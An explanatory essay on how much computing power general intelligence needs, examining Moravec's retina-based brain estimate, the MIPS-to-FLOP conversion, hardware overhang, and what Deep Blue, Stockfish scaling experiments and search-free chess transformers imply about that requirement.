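# How much computation general intelligence requires, and what narrow AI milestones reveal about it

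## What the question asks and how computation is measured

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out most of the intellectual tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers have tried for decades to estimate how much processing power a computer would need to have it. Some start from the brain and estimate what a machine would need to do the same work. Others start from milestones, the first times a machine matched or beat people at a specific task, and extrapolate from the hardware it used.

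Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did both in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second, an older measure of computer speed) and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) contains readers' comments and his replies. One comment, by the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, discussed Deep Blue, the chess machine that had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov the year before. Moravec had rated it at 3 million MIPS within chess. Clemmensen believed that Deep Blue had 256 specialised circuits for evaluating positions, and guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of each one. Less than $6,000 of parts would then give a high-end desktop the same power, and it could be used for tasks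 other than chess. If so, he concluded, the hardware for human-level AI was already available and the rest was "a small matter of programming".

He put an ironic "merely" before that phrase, so he probably did not think the programming was easy. His claim was about the hardware, and it is an example of a sufficiency claim, which is a claim that some program, known or unknown, would make a given amount of hardware generally intelligent. Moravec's reply discussed the merits of specialised chips but did not dispute the conclusion, although by his own estimate the machine had only about a thirtieth of the power required.

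Sufficiency claims affect forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Katja Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, argued that human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive around when hardware reaches the level of the brain, and that if this point had clearly passed without human-level AI arriving, one could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important. Sufficiency claims also matter for what happens once the software exists. In a hardware overhang, available hardware far exceeds what general intelligence requires and only the software is missing. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* explains that the first developer to succeed could then probably run many copies at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) raises the possibility that the developer could instead put much more hardware behind a single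 system and perhaps get something well beyond human ability. Without an overhang, the first such system would be expensive and rare. An overhang would also make limits on chips less effective at holding AI back, since improved software can run on existing chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly argues that manufacturing constraints would not slow software improvements.

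### Narrow and general systems

Deep Blue was a narrow system, built for a single task. There is less agreement about what would count as a general one. *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) compares several proposals. Some researchers require human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. François Chollet requires a system to generalise and acquire new skills at least as well as a person does, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments. Bennett's own standard is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

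The amount of computation required depends on whether general intelligence means performing a fixed list of tasks or coping with unfamiliar ones. A collection of finished programs, with a switch to select the right one, could in principle cover a fixed list. A system that has to cope with unfamiliar tasks must do some of its learning while it works, so the computation for that learning counts as part of running the system.

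### Running, training and research

Clemmensen's $6,000 would have bought running compute, the operations per second that a finished system needs to work at human speed. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a system by learning. It is usually measured in FLOP, and running compute in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a pair of floating-point numbers, which the computer stores as a set of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation.

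Training a system can take far more computation than running it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train. A computer that performed 10^10 FLOP/s could classify a picture every second but would need about thirty years to train the network. Moravec had expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to do the learning once and copy the results into many cheaper machines.

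Researchers also use computation to find out what to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three AI companies divided their research and development budgets for computing. The training runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The rest went to uses such as trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. The estimates also have wide error bars. Still, they suggest that working out how to train a model costs far more than the final run.

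A desktop computer could therefore have enough compute to run a general intelligence, even if training the program would take a data centre and nobody has yet done the experiments that would show what to train.

### MIPS, FLOP/s and what they leave out

Moravec counted in MIPS and most later authors count in FLOP/s, so comparing their estimates requires a rough conversion. An instruction may add two numbers, compare them or fetch one from memory, and the amount of work done per instruction varies between processors. Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, objected that MIPS ratings depend heavily on the benchmark and the processor design, and are good for order-of-magnitude estimates at best. Moravec answered that the benchmark suites he used usually agreed to within a factor of two.

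Ten years later Sandberg and Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, compared the two measures across historical computers. The logarithms of MIPS and FLOP/s had a correlation of 0.79, and FLOP/s grew roughly as MIPS to the power 0.89, but the conversion factor varied between machines by at least a factor of 100. Grace wrote their fit as

MFLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

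where one MFLOP/s is a million FLOP/s. Moravec's 100 million MIPS then comes to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 0.03 PFLOP/s (1 PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). Counting one FLOP per instruction would give 10^14. A hundredfold spread centred on Grace's figure would run from 3 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^14, so nothing should hang on a factor of three in such comparisons.

A chip's FLOP/s rating depends on how precisely numbers are stored and on whether it refers to peak or achieved speed. For the H800, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 1.5 × 10^15 if numbers are stored in 8 bits instead of 16. They assume that the main phase of training achieves only 15 to 35% of the peak. Estimates based on peak and achieved speed can therefore differ by more than two generations of hardware do.

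A computer also has to store data and move it around. In 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine CM-2 with 4,096 small processors. Communication delays kept him from getting more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation delivered 20. Memory can also be an obstacle. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connection strengths and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's own estimates assume adequate memory and bandwidth, and he warns that one cannot tell from them alone which actual computers would be sufficient.

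AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses a direct measure of communication, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is how fast a machine can follow links in a large network. It estimates 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain. If brains had the same ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS as computers, roughly 500 to 1, that would correspond to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, hundreds to thousands of times the converted Moravec figure. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have the same ratio, and there is no obvious reason they should.

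With specialised chips, the amount of computation a milestone used also depends on whether one counts the machine's power at its task or its general-purpose power. Deep Blue handled chess moves like a 3-million-MIPS computer, but its general-purpose power was only a thousand MIPS. Moravec thought a universal machine might need ten or more times the resources of one specialised for the task.

### What follows from a milestone by logic alone

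Suppose that a machine with running compute H beats the best human at chess. Write c(chess) for the smallest running compute with which any program, including programs nobody has written, could do the same. The match proves that

c(chess) ≤ H

and it proves nothing stronger. Carlsmith has an analogy for this gap between "enough" and "required". Someone who counts the bricks in an old bridge learns that 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, but does not learn how few would do.

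Let G be the smallest running compute for a general system. If the system must be able to play chess at that level, G is at least c(chess), and it is also at least the compute needed for the hardest task in the system's repertoire. G need not be as large as the sum of all the tasks, because people do not play chess and translate contracts at the same moment. (Memory does add up, since the system has to store what it knows about everything.) H and G are both at least c(chess), but either could be the larger. With H at 3 million MIPS, the 1997 match is compatible with a G of 300 million MIPS, if following a conversation takes far more computation than chess. It is also compatible with a G of 300,000 MIPS, if a more efficient chess program could play at that level on a fraction of Deep Blue's hardware and the other tasks needed little compute.

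A lower bound on the computation needed for one task would also be a lower bound for general intelligence, but milestones do not provide lower bounds. Neither do failures on weaker machines, which show only that the programs people tried were inadequate. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) came closest to arguing for a lower bound. It discussed AI researchers who believed that existing hardware was sufficient and only the concepts were missing. Moravec found this plausible for reasoning but preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data per second. Any program must at least read its input, but reading each byte once takes only millions of operations per second. Most of the computation he had in mind came from weighing thousands or millions of hypotheses against the data, as existing vision and speech programs did, and a better program might need fewer hypotheses.

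Inferring G from H requires an extra premise, usually proportionality. It assumes that a person uses some fraction f of the brain's activity for the task (the task fraction), and that the rest of intelligence takes a machine as much computation per unit of brain activity as this task did. G is then about H/f. Moravec took f to be 1/30 for Kasparov at the chessboard, which brought Deep Blue roughly into line with his figure for the brain. Clemmensen's conclusion would require f to be close to 1, or the remaining tasks to need much less computation than chess. The match itself doesn't establish either value of f, but evidence from other tasks can support or undermine the premise.

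The milestones may be a biased sample. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided the fields in which Moravec saw progress keeping pace with hardware, such as chess, image analysis and speech recognition, because those fields seemed limited by processor speed. These researchers preferred problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. If they were right about the difference, milestones come disproportionately from tasks where raw speed helps. Moravec replied that they were wrong, because most human skill is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and enormous amounts of accumulated knowledge.

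### Whether anyone could find the program

A sufficiency claim says that a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone could find it. With no limit on memory, such a claim is nearly trivial, because a huge table listing the right response to every possible input would need hardly any arithmetic. Carlsmith rules out such cases by excluding unrealistic amounts of memory. He still leaves aside what he calls findability, the question of which systems feasible training and engineering could produce, and says repeatedly that the right software may be very hard to create.

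Forecasters mostly need to know how easily an efficient design can be found. In *Taboo compute overhang*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, and a plurality thought it meant that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The participant did not find that concept useful. Another agreed that it was useless unless one could also discuss the probability of finding an especially efficient design. They suggested using the term for the possibility that one or a few easily found insights would let someone build general AI with far less computation than the largest training runs so far. Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational neuroscientist, made a similar complaint to Moravec in 1998. He wrote that Japan's Fifth Generation project had emphasised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and that little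 had come of it. He argued that a machine needed the proper structure as well as speed.

Moravec argued that people would find the programs. He estimated that evolution produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 survival experiments, and he thought engineers had already made much of the same progress, so a feasible amount of trial and error should be enough. When Hanson asked whether it would be better to dismiss most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest, Moravec built a small model. In it, a thousand researchers each have a workstation that starts at 100 MIPS and doubles every year for the same money, reaching 100 million MIPS in year 20. If half of them are dismissed and the savings go to hardware, the rest reach that level in year 19. Ten researchers with a supercomputer each would reach it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error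 in that time, since many contributions depend on luck.

Hanson replied that the model was incomplete because it left out how many trials the discovery would take, what each trial would cost, and how the rate of successful trials depended on both people and machines. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

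## Moravec's comparison of the retina with computer vision

Moravec needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict when hardware would be cheap enough. Most of the brain was too poorly understood to say what it computed, so he began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers knew roughly what the retina did and had written robot vision programs that did something similar.

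A human retina has about 100 million neurons. About a million of their fibres leave the eye as the optic nerve. Each fibre carries signals from its own patch of the image and indicates differences in light intensity across space (an edge) or over time (motion). Moravec took the retina to process about ten images a second, and estimated that a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion. The retina's work then comes to

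10^6 patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. He put the volume of the brain at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina, so the whole brain comes to

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

or 10^14 instructions per second. Deep Blue's strength at chess served him as a rough check.

Both inputs are rough. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec wrote that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions, though he still rated the retina at "over 1,000 MIPS". At 300 instructions, the retina would need 3,000 MIPS and the estimate for the brain would triple. The size ratio depends on which tissue counts as retina. In 1998 he described a sheet less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times larger. In 2000 he counted only the image-processing circuitry, without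 the light detectors. He described this as a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which gives a ratio of about 50,000. With the wider patch and the full thickness, the ratio would be about 10,000 and the estimate for the brain would be 10 million MIPS. Moravec called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

His figure also assumes very efficient software. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He had in mind programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without imitating each cell. In *Ripples and Puddles* he added that representing every neuron would take more computation, "maybe a lot",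 but would make a program easier to find because there would be fewer possible designs. Engineers already had a program that worked at the level of neuron groups for the retina but not for most of the brain, so the estimate assumes that equally economical programs exist for the rest.

### Scaling by volume or by neuron count

Moravec revised his estimate upwards twice, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). His first attempt, written up in 1974, compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and gave about 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

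Moravec defended the change in his reply to Sandberg. Two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to have maximised useful computation per unit of volume rather than per cell. One neuron with ten thousand synapses (connections to other cells) might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. By his 1998 figures, the retina needs 10 instructions per second for each of its neurons, and the brain needs 1,000. Scaling by volume therefore assumes that the average brain neuron does a hundred times as much computation as the average retinal neuron, which Moravec supported with an argument from evolution but no measurements.

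Sandberg thought volume was the wrong basis for comparison because the brain and retina are built differently. He put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But a smaller ratio gives a smaller brain estimate, 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is ten to a hundred times below Moravec's. Moravec did not mention this error in his reply, but his own earlier estimate from counting neurons was 10^13 operations per second, or 10 million MIPS.

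Sandberg also doubted that the retina was typical. It is highly optimised and repetitive, and it has to be flat to work. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, appears to be a dense three-dimensional network, which could have significantly more computing power. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He thought his figure could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue. But he thought it could also be too low, since tissue that does not have to be transparent leaves more room for good designs.

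Sandberg made a second estimate that did not depend on the retina. He assumed that the cortex consists of about 10^8 columns, each with around 100 neurons and representing a single unit of thought. He also assumed that each column is linked to about 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes (nerve pulses) per second, the links carry 10^16 spikes per second. If a computer needs one instruction to handle each spike, the cortex requires 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

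This number is no firmer than Moravec's. Sandberg started from 30 billion cells, which at 100 per column makes 3 × 10^8 columns, but he rounded this to 10^8. The number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so without the rounding his answer would be about nine times higher. His firing rate of 100 spikes per second could be too high. Carlsmith assumes that an average synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and he very much doubts a rate of 100. Sandberg's rate makes sense if it refers to a whole column, since 100 neurons that each fire once a second produce 100 spikes. If it refers to a single neuron, Carlsmith's rates would bring the total down to between 10 million and 100 million MIPS.

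Moravec objected to counting switching events at all, although he had done so himself in 1974. He argued that the amount of useful computation a given number of events produces depends on how the system is built, and he cared only about the result, "not the fuss in doing it". Another commentator, Paul Hughes, suggested that microtubules, protein structures inside cells, might raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied similarly that he had compared the output of the whole retina with that of a program, so the comparison already included whatever went on inside the cells, unless the retina produced results that nobody yet suspected.

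This is an advantage of starting from function, but later work suggests that the retina does more than Moravec's program. Carlsmith cites a 2013 study of mice by Trenholm and colleagues, who found a network of retinal cells that registers the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same position whatever the object's speed. A program that detects edges and motion at each point would not necessarily do that. Neural networks trained to predict the activity of retinal neurons can also take a lot of computation, and some estimates scaled up from them are higher than Moravec's. Carlsmith treats those estimates as weak evidence. He gives little weight to scaling from the retina in general, because it is unclear how much computation a full imitation would take and how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. Moravec's 1,000 MIPS is best read as the computation needed for the part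 of the retina's work that engineers had managed to copy.

### The ladder of vision tasks

Moravec's second line of evidence was the history of computer vision. He argued that, over thirty years, each tenfold increase in computer speed had made a harder task possible.

| Speed | What vision programs could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as in cruise missiles and early self-driving vans |
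| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads, as Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles did |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Moravec extrapolated the last entry. Programs that could find objects in clutter took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer, and he calculated how fast a computer would have to be to do the same job in a few seconds. He had no data beyond that because, as he put it, research careers were too short and computer memories too small for more elaborate experiments.

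Like any milestone, each entry gives only an upper limit on the computation a task requires, and better software can lower that limit. Moravec's group had long thought that three-dimensional maps required too much computation, but in 1992 it found ways to reduce the amount needed a hundredfold. By 2000 its mapping program could process more than one camera view per second at 1,000 MIPS. Without that reduction, the same method would have needed 100,000 MIPS.

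Faster machines also changed how people wrote programs. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from code that programmers had carefully hand-tuned. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with many hypotheses, using so many adjustable settings that automatic learning set them better than programmers could. For example, programs for reading printed text in the late 1980s were written for 10-MIPS computers and relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Because hardware and methods improved together, the ladder can't separate their contributions to the progress.

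### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990, although computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful. Moravec argued that this was consistent with intelligence depending on computing power, because the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS for the whole period.

According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), AI programs ran on $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, when military funding was generous. Researchers had to make do with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Each move to a cheaper machine cancelled the gains in computing power per dollar. This was partly by choice, because some researchers, including John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were already sufficient. Moravec had reason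 to disagree, since in 1980 his robot, the Stanford Cart, needed five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles with a computer of about 1 MIPS.

After 1990, prices stopped falling and computing power began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks at 50 MIPS, so at 1 MIPS it would have taken nearly five years.

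Hanson's question about dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest assumed that progress depended on the typical researcher's machine. If it depended instead on the fastest machine available to anyone in AI, he said, Moravec had to show that this had also stayed near 1 MIPS. Moravec replied that, with a few exceptions such as chess, AI had no access to supercomputers, and that the few millions spent on the field over decades would not have bought one. He said that giving the computers from 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have increased the power at those sites a hundredfold, equivalent to about seven years of progress, but that the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic even this would have been worthwhile, since a hundredth of the researchers sharing a tenth of the money would each still have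 more. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, and claimed only that computing power set the pace of progress "under current circumstances".

Hanson's point about the choice of fields is a bigger problem for the argument. Chess programs ran on fast machines throughout and kept improving, which fits Moravec's account, but we can infer little from this about fields where the obstacle is a program's lack of knowledge. Since Moravec said that human skill needs knowledge as well as speed, Hanson asked whether faster hardware would bring the knowledge any sooner. Moravec accepted that larger AI systems would need far more experiments and data than researchers had produced, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would supply them.

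Moravec gave Duch another argument for the importance of scale. A human brain is only about a thousand times the size of a mouse's, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. He estimated that AI researchers had been trying to reach it with computers a hundred million times too weak. If his figure for the brain is anywhere near right, this explains why early programs failed so badly at seeing and moving, but it doesn't establish whether more hardware alone would have made them succeed.

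### How the forecast turned out

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and doubted that anyone would dedicate a supercomputer to running one. When another commentator, David Villa, suggested spending $20 million to prove that human-level AI was possible, Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions and that too few people expected the investment to pay off. AI companies have since spent far more than that on computing, so he was wrong about who would buy the hardware first.

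He was close to right about the hardware. A gaming card sold in 2022 could do about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and Moravec's figure for the brain converts to between 3 × 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. High-end personal computers had about 1,000 MIPS in 2000, so their power must have doubled roughly every fifteen months to reach that level by 2022. That is slower than the yearly doubling of the 1990s, but fast enough to reach his figure about eight years before his deadline. Cheap hardware for robots also came close. *You Are Here (Update)* (2018), a blog post by a robot developer, describes a $1,299 computer rated at 30 trillion operations per second, but doesn't specify the type of operation.

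The card's rating is a peak speed, reached only when it can do many similar calculations at once, whereas Moravec rated computers by benchmarks meant to represent ordinary programs. The card also falls far short on memory. Moravec estimated that the brain's synapses store the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, and he thought a computer working at human pace should have about one megabyte for each MIPS. Gaming cards of 2022 had a few dozen gigabytes at most, thousands of times less. He had noticed that video processors were an exception to his rule, with many MIPS for each megabyte, and a descendant of those processors reached his target for speed.

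In 2022 no known program could make such a card generally intelligent. This is consistent with Moravec's paper, which allowed another half century for machines to master the hardest human skills, though in one reply he wrote of working towards AI "around 2020". His forecasts for simpler robots can be tested earlier. In 2000 he suggested that by about 2010 robots with 5,000 MIPS and the abilities of a lizard might be able to do almost any simple chore. *You Are Here (Update)* reported in 2005 that its author's group was starting to use a processor that did about 200 billion FLOP/s, which put the group's robots in the range of a mouse on Moravec's scale. Counting one FLOP per instruction, that is forty times the power Moravec had assigned to the lizard. Yet in 2010 nobody was selling a robot that could do almost any simple chore.

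Either the lizard's abilities take more computation than Moravec thought, or the hardware was sufficient and the programs were missing. The same two explanations could apply to the gaming card. Moravec accepted in 1999 that he would be wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. But applying that test requires knowing how much power is enough, and his only estimate of that came from the retina.

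## What chess and Go machines show about hardware

In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and Moravec used the match to check the figure he had obtained from the retina. Deep Blue's design went back to Belle, a chess computer that Ken Thompson built at Bell Labs in the 1970s. Belle's circuits were laid out like a chessboard, with wires running the way the pieces move, so it could evaluate a position and find every legal move almost instantly. Deep Blue had hundreds of chips wired this way. It examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves (moves by one side).

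Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a position. Moravec multiplied the two figures to find how fast an ordinary computer would have to be to keep up:

200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second

or about 3 million MIPS. This is 1/30 of the 100 million MIPS he had estimated for the whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, whom he considered probably the best player ever, could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. The match had been close. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew three and resigned the last. Moravec treated the two sides as nearly equal in strength and concluded that the result supported his estimate for the brain.

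### Where the 1/30 came from

Dividing Deep Blue's running compute, H, by the task fraction, f, gives

3.2 million MIPS ÷ (1/30) = 96 million MIPS

for the whole brain, almost exactly what Moravec expected. But he had no independent measurement of f. He compared Deep Blue's speed with the retina-based estimate, found a ratio of 1/30, and judged that ratio believable.

Other estimates of the brain's computing power, differing by a factor of a thousand, would have passed the same check. Moravec's earlier estimate, from counting neurons, was 10 million MIPS. By that estimate, Kasparov used about a third of his brain's power in the match, which seems plausible for the best player in history. Sandberg's figure of 10^10 MIPS would make the fraction about 1/3,000, which is also plausible, since people did not evolve to play chess.

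The fraction is hard to measure because it depends on both the share of the brain that is active during a game and how well that tissue is suited to chess compared with a program written for the purpose. Moravec's figures for arithmetic show how low the second can be. He put people's general-purpose calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. That is less than 10^-14 of his estimate for the whole brain. If f were 1/30 for arithmetic, the whole brain would manage fewer than 30 instructions a second.

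Moravec knew that people are worse at some tasks than at others. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. He argued that an exceptional player like Kasparov might get unusually good use out of his brain at chess, and added in *Power and Presence* that hardly anyone else could reach 1/30. A club player has a brain of about the same size but loses to a much slower machine, so the fraction for a club player must be lower. We can always choose a fraction for each player that gives the brain the same capacity, but then we learn nothing about that capacity from the games.

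### The same strength on slower machines

The other input, H, was far too high an estimate of what chess requires. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program. He simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, an open-source chess program from 2016, played slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. To imitate a slower computer, he reduced the number of positions Stockfish could examine. He then used old benchmarks to convert these limits into MIPS.

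Hippke measured strength in Elo points, a scale based on game results, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75%. Kasparov was at about 2850, and Stockfish dropped to that level at 68 MIPS. A desktop computer with a 100 MHz 486 processor, which Intel introduced in 1994, delivers about 70 MIPS. Hippke thought his compute figures were probably off by about 20% and certainly by less than half.

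In August 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. At 16,000 instructions per position, that is at most 320 MIPS. Its opponents were well below world-championship level, so the result is weaker evidence about Kasparov's level than about grandmaster play in general.

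If f stays at 1/30, the implied brain shrinks with each program:

| Machine | Speed at chess | Implied brain if f = 1/30 | f needed for a brain of 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 3.2 million MIPS | 96 million MIPS | 1/31 |
| Pocket Fritz 4 on a phone, 2009 | 320 MIPS | 9,600 MIPS | 1/310,000 |
| Stockfish 8, slowed to Kasparov's level | 68 MIPS | 2,040 MIPS | 1/1,500,000 |

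If the hardware needed to match Kasparov at chess measured the power of his brain, the last row would put his whole brain at about two retinas, less than half of what Moravec assigned to a lizard. The estimate falls as programs improve because it measures the computation a particular method needs, which for Deep Blue was 3 million MIPS. Stockfish examines far fewer positions because it is better at selecting which ones to search.

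Hippke's exact figure is less certain than his error estimate suggests. A year later Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors instead of converting through MIPS, and moved the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. He also published the strength of Stockfish at each level of compute:

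| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The later date looks cautious. Hippke's ratings assume 22.5 seconds per move. He lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 per move, which is enough for a rating of around 2980. He warned that the speeds he matched to each year could be off by a factor of a few for old machines. Even if Kasparov's level took 500 MIPS, which Moravec gave as the power of AI researchers' computers in 1998, the implied estimate for the brain would be only 15,000 MIPS.

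The ratings come from games between programs, so 2850 on this list may not mean the same as 2850 among people. A reader of a related post also pointed out that games between two copies of one program tend to exaggerate the value of extra speed. If so, slowed-down Stockfish was stronger than the table suggests, and Kasparov's level takes even less hardware. But Hippke gave Stockfish one gigabyte of memory, which a 486 could handle in principle but which was almost unheard of at the time. Stockfish uses memory to store positions it has already examined, so it would have played somewhat worse on a typical machine of that era.

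The table also shows strongly diminishing returns. Cutting the number of positions by a factor of 128, from 17.5 million to 137,000, lowers Stockfish's rating by 325 points. Cutting it by another factor of 32 lowers the rating by more than 1,000 points. Adding a great deal of hardware to a fast machine therefore brings only a small improvement. Very slow machines provide too little computation for a good program, and Hippke found that its advantage over old programs narrowed on 386-type computers. He guessed that better algorithms would never reduce the computation needed by more than a factor of a thousand.

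Chess is therefore a rare case in which a claim that hardware was sufficient could be checked afterwards. Anyone who said in the mid-1990s that an ordinary desktop computer was already powerful enough to beat the world champion would have been roughly right. Yet home computers reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, on hardware many times faster, and the program in Hippke's test did not exist until 2016. Someone who knew in 1994 that the hardware was sufficient could not have predicted from that how long the program would take to write.

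A 486 could have run Stockfish, but writing the program may also have required the faster computers that came later. Stockfish's developers test each change to the code by playing thousands of quick games, which would have been impractical on a 486. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, raised this problem when he offered up to $10,000 for a more careful version of Hippke's experiment. Modern programs can contain opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb that took large computers to produce, and he wanted to exclude any that nobody could have afforded to produce in the old program's day. Hippke expected opening books and endgame tables to matter little, but the knowledge built into the program itself could still matter.

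### Networks that play without searching

Neural networks greatly widen the gap between the computation needed to run a game-playing program and the computation needed to develop it. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves and judged positions, and a search used the network's output to decide which lines to explore. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues later did without the search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), they had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, and trained networks to predict its evaluations. Each network plays the legal move it rates highest. The largest had 270 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, or very fast chess, against people on the website Lichess.

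Memorisation cannot explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the network's training data. The network may still do something like looking ahead in its own layers, and other researchers have found signs of this in a related chess network. But the amount of computation per move is fixed. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) puts it at 427 billion FLOP for the network by Ruoss and colleagues. Monroe and Chalmers also trained their own networks, which took better account of the geometry of the board. One of these played slightly better than the Ruoss network, rated 2347 against 2299 on the same scale, with 12.8 billion FLOP per move. A much smaller one reached 2105 with 214 million.

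Running compute in FLOP/s depends on how much time the network has for each move. At one move a second, 12.8 billion FLOP per move is 1.28 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and with f at 1/30 the implied estimate for the brain is about 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s. That is roughly 80 to 260 times lower than Moravec's figure, depending on how one converts MIPS to FLOP/s. At three minutes a move, the usual average in serious tournaments, the same computation per move would give an estimate 180 times smaller.

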